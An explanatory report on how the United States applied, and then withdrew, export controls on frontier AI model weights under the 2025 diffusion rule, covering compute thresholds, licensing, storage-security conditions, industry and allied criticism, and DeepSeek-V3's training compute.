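# How government knowledge of frontier AI capabilities shaped export controls on model weights

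## Model weights, export licenses and compute thresholds

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The United States has long applied such controls to encryption, weapons parts and advanced computer chips. In January 2025 it first applied them to the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation usually known as the diffusion rule, required a license to export the weights of certain models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The control never took practical effect because in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according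 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS removed the control from the regulations in November 2026. In June of that year, the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days.

Whether officials acted because of what they knew about frontier models (the most capable models of the day) depends on some technical and legal detail, as does whether rivals, especially China, saw the controls as hostile.

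### What a copy of the weights gives away

A developer first designs an architecture, a long series of mathematical operations, and writes it in code. At that stage the model turns any input into nonsense. During training, the developer feeds in large amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly scores the outputs and adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the outputs improve. The finished parameters are the weights. Anyone who has them and knows the architecture can run the model.

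BIS argued for controlling model weights because they are harder to obtain than a model's architecture. Developers often publish their architectures, and a competent engineer can reverse-engineer many of the others. Producing weights, according to the diffusion rule, takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

Stealing a model's weights is far cheaper than training the model, according to a 2024 report from the research organization RAND. The computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that make a model expensive all go into producing its weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief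 may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running a model (inference) at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At that 2024 price, a billion tokens of output would cost about $5,000.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model but not the developer's training data, training code or chips, so the stolen model is a poor starting point for building its successor.

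Most people never hold a frontier model's weights. They use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the developer's servers. The developer can monitor their requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and build in safeguards, for instance against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Someone who holds the weights can use the model without this supervision, copy the file and send it to others. As BIS noted, they can also remove the safeguards more easily. The diffusion rule therefore controlled where the weights went but placed no new restrictions on use through apps and APIs. A foreign customer could still query a model whose weights the developer could not ship without authorization.

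Theft of this kind is a real risk. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, so an unauthorized transfer is easier to notice than the loss of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

### How a US export control works

The first layer of the Export Administration Regulations, the American export rules for commercial and dual-use items, is jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover every item in the United States, every item of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain controlled American parts or are produced from American technology, with a list of exclusions. An enormous range of ordinary goods is therefore subject to the regulations, but exporting them does not necessarily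 require a license.

Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes an item by its technical properties and has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items that fall under the regulations but have no entry belong to a residual category called EAR99. The diffusion rule added an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

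The exporter then checks the entry against the destination, recipient and intended use to see whether the shipment needs a license. The intended use can matter as much as the destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS began in November 2026 to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips are in another country. License exceptions let a company ship without applying if it meets stated conditions.

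If no exception fits, the company applies for a license. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has attached to the requirement, which can make it anything from a formality to a ban. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade officials to grant a license they would otherwise refuse. A policy of denial is stricter still. The diffusion rule combined two of these policies for chips. For many countries, BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to that country reached a fixed allocation, and then apply a policy of denial.

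BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to a researcher in San Francisco who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada. Because the diffusion rule listed model weights as technology, an AI company that shared weights with its own foreign staff could have been exporting them. BIS avoided this by exempting people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a group of partner countries.

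The regulations' scope provisions exclude unclassified technology or software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. A company may therefore need a license to send its model weights privately to one partner abroad, but not to post the same weights online for everyone, including that partner. This oddity runs through the whole debate over weights. Models whose weights are publicly posted are called open-weight models.

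The exclusion has limits. Certain encryption software remains controlled even after publication, as do files that let a machine tool produce a gun frame or receiver, an exception that BIS added in 2020. BIS could have narrowed the exclusion again in 2025 to control open-weight models, but it chose not to. A related exclusion covers fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but it doesn't protect closed-weight developers, because results fall under the regulations as soon as a company decides to keep them proprietary.

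### Counting operations

The 10^26 in the diffusion rule refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Papers often write it as FLOP, for floating-point operations. Nobody has to count them one by one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses what it calls the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

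Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a good worked example because Meta disclosed the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

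6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That matches the figure Meta reports and is 38% of the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. The control would not have applied to this model in any case, because Meta published the weights. Small models fall far below the threshold. *UberWeb* puts Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, at 1.7 × 10^24, even though its developers used 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta.

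Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, and the formula counts only those. A hypothetical model might have a trillion parameters but use 50 billion at a time. Training it on Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the Llama figure, even though the model would be more than twice as large on disk.

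### Why regulators use compute as a stand-in

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a compute threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Its two examples are President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act, which sets it at 10^25. Meta's Llama model exceeds the European threshold but not the American one.

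Governments worry about what AI models can do, and would presumably prefer to regulate that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that indexing rules to capabilities would be more direct, but points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it. Developers know how much compute they will use much earlier. BIS explained in the diffusion rule that they set a compute budget before training begins, and that for a given architecture, more compute goes with better performance. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone, since only a few companies can afford a frontier training run.

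Even writers sympathetic to compute thresholds make modest claims for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as an initial filter, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says their main attraction is that they easily, if imperfectly, identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

Compute thresholds have considerable flaws, and a fixed number becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer who matched Meta's 2024 run would pass 10^26 operations some eight months later. The same paper notes that no regime has an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report, or of catching developers who get around a threshold, for example by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's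 outputs). A model can also often do better on a hard problem if its operator uses more computing power while it works on the answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any obligation to that use.

A government can set a compute threshold without testing a single model. Defenders of thresholds count this as a strength, and it is also the property that matters most for judging what officials knew. The 10^26 figure was already in an American executive order more than a year before BIS used it for export control, so its appearance in the diffusion rule is, on its own, weak evidence that officials had learned something alarming about a particular system. They may have, but showing that requires other evidence.

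### From knowledge to a rival's response

The claim that government knowledge produced these controls, and that the controls then fed a race, is really a chain of five steps:

1. Officials learn something about what frontier models can do, from developers' reports, their own tests, intelligence or public sources.
2. They estimate a danger, such as help with a biological weapon, or a lead, meaning how far American models or chips are ahead of China's.
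3. They impose a control.
4. A rival government interprets the control, perhaps as a precaution against terrorists and thieves, perhaps as an attempt to hold its country back.
5. The rival responds, for instance with countermeasures or a faster program of its own, or does nothing it was not already going to do.

Any step in this causal chain can fail. Officials might have good information about a model and still choose a threshold because it was already available. A rival might publicly call a control hostile without changing its plans, or its supposed response might have begun years earlier. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that one caused another.

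The diffusion rule drew on two motives that support different kinds of control. Fear that a terrorist group might obtain a model is a reason to keep the weights from everyone who cannot guard them, while a wish to stay ahead of China is a reason to target China. A Chinese official has much better grounds for resenting the second kind of control.

In the press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials defended the controls by arguing that increasingly capable models will help malicious actors build weapons and mount cyberattacks, so the government should keep the most advanced weights from them while letting trusted partners retain access. Critics argue that such controls burden American companies and their foreign customers and do little to stop capabilities from spreading by other routes. Others consider the controls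 escalatory because China sees them as an effort to contain it and speeds up its own program, which leaves both countries less safe.

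## The case for controlling weights: the January 2025 rule

BIS released the diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule extended existing limits on advanced chips to most of the world and added the control on model weights. BIS thought both measures were necessary because the chip limits would make it hard for a hostile government to train a frontier model, and the weight control would make it hard to obtain one that somebody else had trained. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but BIS abandoned the rule before then.

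### Why officials wanted the control

AI models were already helping ordinary people write code and use scientific tools that had once required special training, and BIS began its case by predicting that later models would give the same help to people with bad intentions. Its fullest example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which might supply protocols and troubleshooting advice that would let someone without expertise design and produce a weapon cheaply. BIS also listed cyberattacks, military and intelligence uses, and mass surveillance, and it cited assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, added that "countries of concern" were already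 abusing AI, including American AI, in such ways.

Weights are also unusually hard to contain because, unlike chips, they can be copied any number of times and sent anywhere at once. BIS therefore considered even a single leak extremely dangerous. If a terrorist organization obtained the weights of an advanced model, it could have all of the model's capabilities permanently, and officials would struggle to stop further copies from spreading.

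The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Those restrictions are much less effective if a buyer who cannot get the chips can get the finished model. There is also little point in guarding a model's weights from someone who can buy enough chips to train an equivalent. BIS relied on this link, reasoning that a hostile actor without the chips to train a model would need someone else's weights.

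Experience with chips also led BIS to require a license for exporting weights to any country, not only to countries it distrusted. Public reporting had identified Chinese companies that used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and BIS thought weights would be even easier to divert. It accepted that the risk varied greatly between countries, but held that some risk remained even with a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls.

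Officials also openly wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, though none of the preceding arguments depends on that goal. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership" and said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails." The statute behind the export controls encourages this thinking by treating technological leadership as part of national security.

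Restricting exports would not obviously serve that aim. The day after the release, Lennart Heim (2025) asked in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND analysis, whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. BIS conceded that American developers might need to build large computing clusters abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers well. It also conceded that the world would not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless trustworthy foreign companies could obtain large numbers of chips, or the models themselves. A plain ban on exporting weights would have worked against both American leadership and these benefits. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to allow weights to be exported while keeping them secure.

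### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations, subject to an exclusion tied to the best open-weight model. The count included initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning (which adapts a model to a particular purpose), but not collecting and preparing data. BIS's worked example agrees with the standard approximation for training operations.

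BIS also tried to stop companies from getting around the threshold by having one model write the training data for another. Suppose a company trains model A with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit, and keeps the weights private. It then uses A's output to train model B with only 2 × 10^25 operations. If more than a tenth of B's training operations use unpublished data from A, B's total must also include the operations used to train A and to generate that data. The total exceeds 1.1 × 10^26, so B falls under the control even though its own training used a fifth of the threshold. If A's weights were public, the company could leave A's training out of the total.

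BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because it thought it could still control the weights of models above that level. Developers had already stored the weights of smaller models at sites around the world, and foreign companies offered models of similar size, so a lower threshold would have covered models that were already available elsewhere. As further justification, BIS wrote that models below the threshold had shown "concerning capabilities," and that technical experts across the government agreed the next generation, at 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities.

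Of BIS's reasons for the threshold, only its prediction that the barriers would fall at 10^26 operations is about danger. If models below 10^26 were already concerning, danger alone might have justified a lower threshold, but BIS ruled that out on practical grounds. BIS also did not explain in the preamble why the barriers would fall at 10^26 and not at half or twice that number.

### Who could receive the weights

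Sending these weights to any other country required a license. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. One passage of the preamble applies the presumption to every application, but the regulation limits it to recipients from outside this group. BIS chose the partners because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and because it expected their companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests.

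License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only license exception available for weights, let exporters send them without a license application to companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. The receiving company had to keep the weights in a sufficiently secure facility, which could not be in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

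The nationality of the company mattered more than the location of the building. For an American developer with a controlled model, the rule would have worked like this:

| Where the model goes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Its own data center in Ireland | No license, if storage meets the security conditions |
| Its own data center in India | No license, if storage meets the security conditions |
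| An Indian company's data center in India | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| An Indian company's data center in Ireland | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company's data center in China | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| Customers in India who use the model through an API | No license under the weight control |

The review policy for weights was therefore the same for an Indian company as for a Chinese one. The rule's chip provisions were aimed more directly at China. BIS would presume approval for Indian buyers up to a fixed allocation, but presume denial for Chinese buyers at any quantity. The weight control did treat China differently in one respect, because an American company could use the exception to store weights in India but not in China.

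The exemption that let companies share weights with their own foreign staff covered only "permanent regular employees." It had no nationality test, so it extended to a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer. A visiting researcher or an outside collaborator would presumably not have qualified.

### Conditions on storage

The license exception made the weight control largely a security standard for data centers abroad. BIS attached three paragraphs of conditions to the exception, which are reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The conditions would have applied from January 15, 2026, a year after the rule was published.

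The baseline paragraph drew on the US government's requirements for cloud providers that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the facility every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to plan for attempts to seize the chips.

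To prevent theft over a network, the cybersecurity paragraph required the operator to keep weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. The operator also had to determine how much data each interface that could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, needed to send for its legitimate purpose, and cap the flow at that rate. If that rate would let the weights leak out within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

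Some arithmetic gives a sense of how strict this was. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, a thief could extract them in that time at

10^12 ÷ (15.8 × 10^6) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is about half a megabit per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Almost any general-purpose connection to the weights would have exceeded this limit, so in practice operators would have had to restrict outside access to specific functions such as running or fine-tuning the model.

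The personnel paragraph required operators to vet anyone with unescorted access to the data center. They had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies based there. Because this vetting depended on work history, a Chinese citizen who had only worked in California would have passed more easily than an American who had worked for a company in Shanghai. Operators also had to run a program to detect insider threats.

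RAND's 2024 report on theft gives these conditions their best outside support. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 meaningfully distinct ways to attack a system that holds weights. The report sets out five levels of security to match potential attackers, who range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. RAND's stated goal was to improve the security of frontier models, so its findings support guarding weights more than licensing their export, and BIS needed a further reason to choose licensing.

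A determined state might steal model weights despite good precautions. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, said that securing a system against a dedicated attacker with ample resources is extremely hard. Nevo pointed out that Iran had failed to protect its secret nuclear program from a breach, and that most American national security agencies had been breached too. Annual audits are not a strong reason to expect a commercial data center to do better.

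The storage conditions also had a large gap: a developer that kept its weights in the United States exported nothing, so ECCN 4E091 did not oblige it to secure them. Companies that wanted special status to buy chips for data centers abroad had to accept broader security requirements, but this status was optional. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a frontier model in early 2025 would probably have looked first at the developers' own systems, so the control was better suited to keeping American companies from storing weights in poorly secured places than to preventing theft. BIS noted that developers closely guarded their most advanced closed-weight models, and it may have thought that their commercial interest in secrecy was enough to protect weights kept in the United States.

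### Models trained abroad

A foreign company could have trained its own frontier model and sent the weights wherever it liked unless BIS had jurisdiction over them. BIS established jurisdiction with a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology or equipment. BIS in effect treated a data center as a factory and the weights as its product, so the weights were subject to American controls if the chips or servers used to produce them were.

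Under the rule, a French developer that trained a closed-weight model in Norway with 2 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips could have sent the weights to a Swedish company with secure storage, but would have needed an American license to send them to a Brazilian one. The rule would still have applied if the developer had fine-tuned or compressed the model on other hardware. BIS had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology, so few frontier models anywhere would have fallen outside the rule. Read literally, it even covered a closed-weight model that a Chinese company had trained on controlled chips, though it is hard to see how BIS would have enforced that.

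A foreign company might also have rented computing power in the United States. For example, a cloud provider in Virginia could train a model for the American subsidiary of a Brazilian company and give the subsidiary the weights. The weights would still be in the United States, but the subsidiary could easily send them to its parent. BIS added this situation to its list of "red flags," the warning signs that exporters should investigate before proceeding. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither risked aiding a violation.

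BIS would have preferred that nobody train such models outside the trusted countries. A company that bought chips under License Exception AIA generally had to certify that it would not rent the chips to outsiders for training models covered by ECCN 4E091. A data-center operator with special purchasing status needed permission to train those models outside the trusted countries or for companies from outside them.

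The rule also limited how many chips could go to countries that were neither partners nor under an arms embargo. From 2025 to 2027, each could receive up to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power used in American export rules. The White House equated this to 50,000 advanced chips, which implies 15,800 TPP per chip. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, so each chip could perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

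Suppose a country put its entire allocation into one cluster and ran it at 40% of peak speed, a plausible figure for a large training run. The cluster would perform

50,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations per second

and reach 10^26 operations in about 5 million seconds, or 58 days. The allocation alone would therefore not have kept a country below the threshold in ECCN 4E091. BIS seems to have had a moving target in mind. It said the allocation would let these countries develop any model short of the frontier, and it expected leading developers to use far more computing power by the end of the decade. Vetted operators could get bigger allocations of their own, which BIS set to trail the clusters needed for the most advanced models by about 12 months, or one generation.

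The weight control was a backstop for models trained within these limits. If a company in one of these countries used its chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and kept the weights private, it would generally have needed an American license to send those weights abroad.

### Why open weights were exempt

BIS had considered the risks of open-weight models and decided that, "for now," the benefits outweighed them. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged the best open-weight models to be less powerful than the best closed-weight ones, partly because they were trained with less compute and partly because closed-weight developers had secret methods for getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

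Open-weight models largely benefited people without the money or connections to deal with a leading developer. BIS mentioned small research groups working on AI safety or on defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies with specialist knowledge, such as those behind many of the leading translation applications. Governments and independent researchers could also examine an open-weight model themselves. BIS wrote that the only people who could use a closed-weight model's capabilities were its developer, those who had negotiated with the developer or with a company deploying the model, and anyone who had stolen it.

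The exemption is hard to reconcile with BIS's fear of a single leak, since publishing a model makes it available to everyone. BIS's answer depended on open-weight models remaining well behind, and it said the government would keep monitoring them and consider how to respond if the risks grew. The exemption also covered companies that adapted an open-weight model, as long as the additional training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher.

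### A threshold that moves with open models

Exempting open-weight models created another problem. If a powerful open-weight model were available to everyone, requiring licenses for closed-weight models that were no better would help neither American companies nor national security. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed-weight model when they could download an equivalent, so it allowed the threshold to rise.

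A note to ECCN 4E091 sets out the test. Officials take the most advanced published model, as measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. Call that number N. A closed-weight model trained with fewer than N operations is exempt, even if it took more than 10^26. The control applies only when

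training compute ≥ the larger of 10^26 and N

Suppose that matching the most capable open-weight model would take 2 × 10^26 training operations. A closed-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations could then be exported wherever other export rules allow. Exporting one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 would still require a license or an exception. If no open-weight model would take more than 10^26 operations to match, as BIS believed in January 2025, the threshold is 10^26.

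N is an estimate and may differ from the compute the open-weight model's developer used. Better training methods would normally lower it over time, because a later developer could match the model with less compute. To give companies some certainty, BIS let the threshold rise but not fall. Otherwise, a company might have exported a model freely in the spring and found in the autumn that it needed a license.

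To find out whether its model was exempt, a developer could rely on guidance from BIS or on any technical opinions issued by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS for a ruling. The entry did not name the benchmarks or say how to combine them, so much would have depended on choices officials had not yet made.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described the exclusion as covering closed-weight models "less powerful" than the most advanced open-weight one, but the legal test compares compute, which is an imperfect measure of a model's power. If the developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations had secret training methods much better than the published ones, its model might outperform every open-weight model and still escape the control, because N assumes published methods. A less efficient developer could use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train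 a model worse than the best open-weight one and still need a license. BIS's remark about the secret methods of closed-weight developers suggests that the first case would have been common.

The rule controlled a model's weights only as long as the model kept its lead over open-weight models, so the threshold did not correspond to any fixed level of danger either. For example, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might be able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. While no open-weight model comes close to it, the developer needs a license or an exception to send the weights abroad. If someone then publishes an open-weight model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the control on the first model disappears, even though that model is exactly as dangerous as before and the world is probably more dangerous.

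This is defensible. A license cannot make a capability scarce once anyone can download it, and BIS claimed only that the rule would let advanced AI spread in stages. That would give officials and developers time to understand each generation of models and build safeguards before its weights spread worldwide. But BIS could not control how long the delay lasted, because a single company could have ended it at any time by publishing a strong model.

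The lead in question was over models with published weights from any country, not specifically over China. If a Chinese company had matched the best American model, the threshold would have risen only if the company published the weights. An American company publishing a comparable model would have raised it by the same amount.

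## The case against the rule, and its withdrawal

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, attacked the diffusion rule before BIS released it. His *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) called the proposal a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to build government access into encrypted telephones. Chip makers, other cloud companies and foreign governments soon joined him in opposing the rule. Nearly all of them objected to the limits on chips and said little or nothing about model weights. Advocates of open models were the main exception. Withdrawing the rule also removed the control on weights.

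### The cost to American companies

Oracle's best argument was about ordinary cloud computing. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, pointed out that hundreds or thousands of data centers worldwide already used advanced chips for jobs like detecting fraud and running business software, in numbers far too small to raise security concerns. The rule would have regulated nearly all of them. An American cloud company could get broad permission to ship chips abroad only if its facilities met FedRAMP High, the government security standard that BIS also used for storing weights. Glueck said that commercial data centers abroad did not meet it and had no reason to. Clusters large enough to train frontier models use so much power that nobody can hide them, so Glueck wanted BIS to regulate only those.

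The chip maker NVIDIA said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would cover technology already found in gaming PCs. It also accused officials of drafting the rule in secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments only after the rule had taken legal effect, according to its notice. Companies had 120 days to comply, twice as long as Glueck had expected from the draft.

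Glueck also claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. That is hard to believe, because the rule did not restrict sales within the United States, put few limits on partner countries and let most other countries buy up to an allocation. Microsoft said in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, its February 2025 attack on the rule, that it would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States.

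Two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave the fullest reply to the companies. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that most commercial activity could have continued under the rule. A company in a middle-group country could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 of NVIDIA's H100 chips a year without a license, and most data centers held far fewer than the 50,000 that each country could import. They conceded that some restrictions were pointless. One, which they thought did little for security, barred the big cloud providers from putting more than 7% of their AI computing power in any single middle-group country.

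Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also disagreed with Glueck about smuggling. Glueck thought BIS's fear of diversion was unfounded because suppliers kept close track of their chips. They replied that smuggling had already appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. They expected it to move again, perhaps elsewhere in Asia or to Latin America, and to force further rounds of controls. This prediction has partly come true. In November 2026, BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added license requirements for chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

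Very little of this cost came from the weight control. American developers mostly sold access through APIs, which the control did not restrict. Glueck agreed that the United States had to control the development of frontier models abroad, and Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards for data centers. Anthropic, whose future models the control might well have covered, sent BIS recommendations for strengthening the rule, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*.

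### Allies in the second tier

Critics called the 18 partner countries Tier One and the large middle group Tier Two. Ten European Union members were in Tier One and 17, including Poland and the three Baltic states, were in Tier Two. Members of the European Parliament complained that this split divided the single market and endangered a common European approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). On the day BIS released the rule, European commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in a *Joint Statement*.

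The weight control divided Europe more sharply than the chip limits did. A Polish company could have bought chips up to a generous allocation, but it would have faced a presumption of denial for even one copy of a controlled model's weights. A German competitor with secure storage would have needed no license for the weights. Yet the governments' public complaints were about chips. The Hudson Institute quotes the Baltic states' warning of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and harm to AI development.

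Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, told Polish radio that Poland was using fewer than 5,000 advanced chips, less than 10% of its limit (Notes from Poland, 2025). He said the limit would not halt Polish AI development that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term. Microsoft's version of this objection was better because it was about expectations. Customers deciding where to build want to know that they can buy more computing power later, and Microsoft said those in Tier Two now doubted it.

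The rule's defenders mostly conceded this point. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the favored group should have included the whole EU, Switzerland, Israel and Iceland. They also faulted BIS for never mentioning that a country could move up from the middle group, which made the exclusion look permanent. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, suggested that President Trump could keep the rule and promote Poland and the Baltic states to Tier One. BIS could have made these changes without giving up export controls on weights, so the damage to alliances was a much better reason to lengthen the list of partners than to repeal the rule.

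### Customers who might turn to China

Microsoft warned that Tier Two countries would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, most obviously to China. It called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared the danger to the rapid rise of Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier. The Semiconductor Industry Association, in a statement reproduced by the trade-compliance company TecEx, feared "ceding strategic markets to our competitors." *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted a slow drift away from American control rather than an open revolt.

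Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted that excessive restrictions could stimulate Chinese competition. They thought the diffusion rule was mild enough to avoid this and would give Washington leverage. A country could double its chip allocation by signing an agreement with the United States, which gave it a reason to adopt American technology standards and protections. Without the rule, they argued, the United States would lose that leverage and companies would move a strategic technology to countries that did not share American interests.

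Many customers have since turned to Chinese models. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes growing adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world, including in the United States. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper Chinese models that customers can adapt and run on their own machines. The diffusion rule cannot have caused this by restricting sales, because BIS never enforced it. Low prices and downloadable weights apparently attracted customers on their own. An enforced rule might still have sent more business to China, particularly if customers had struggled to get American chips, but there is no way to measure that effect.

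CSIS pointed out that a foreign developer could train a powerful model on American chips and escape the weight control by publishing the weights. BIS wrote the control because it feared leaks, but the control gave developers in Tier Two a reason to publish weights that anyone could then copy.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the threshold

BIS assumed that open-weight models were well behind closed ones and that training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave critics an argument against both assumptions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS in a formal comment that the "DeepSeek moment" showed that American leadership in AI was far from assured. It argued that American developers needed to spread their models globally to collect the usage data their research depended on.

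DeepSeek had published the weights of its V3 model weeks before BIS released the rule. According to DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

which is about 30 times below the threshold of 10^26. Even someone who wrongly counted all 671 billion parameters would get only 6 × 10^25.

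DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are consistent with the total. Initial training took 2.664 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, or about 9.6 billion seconds. To reach the total in that time, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its peak speed for 16-bit operations, which is realistic for a large training run. The later stages of training added only about 5% to the chip-hours. DeepSeek's cost estimate of $5.6 million assumes a rental price of $2 an hour and understates what the company spent because it leaves out earlier research and experiments. The threshold, however, applied only to the operations used to train a model.

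On DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat every other open model and performed about as well as two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It beat them on some tests of mathematics and competitive programming, but trailed both on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks.

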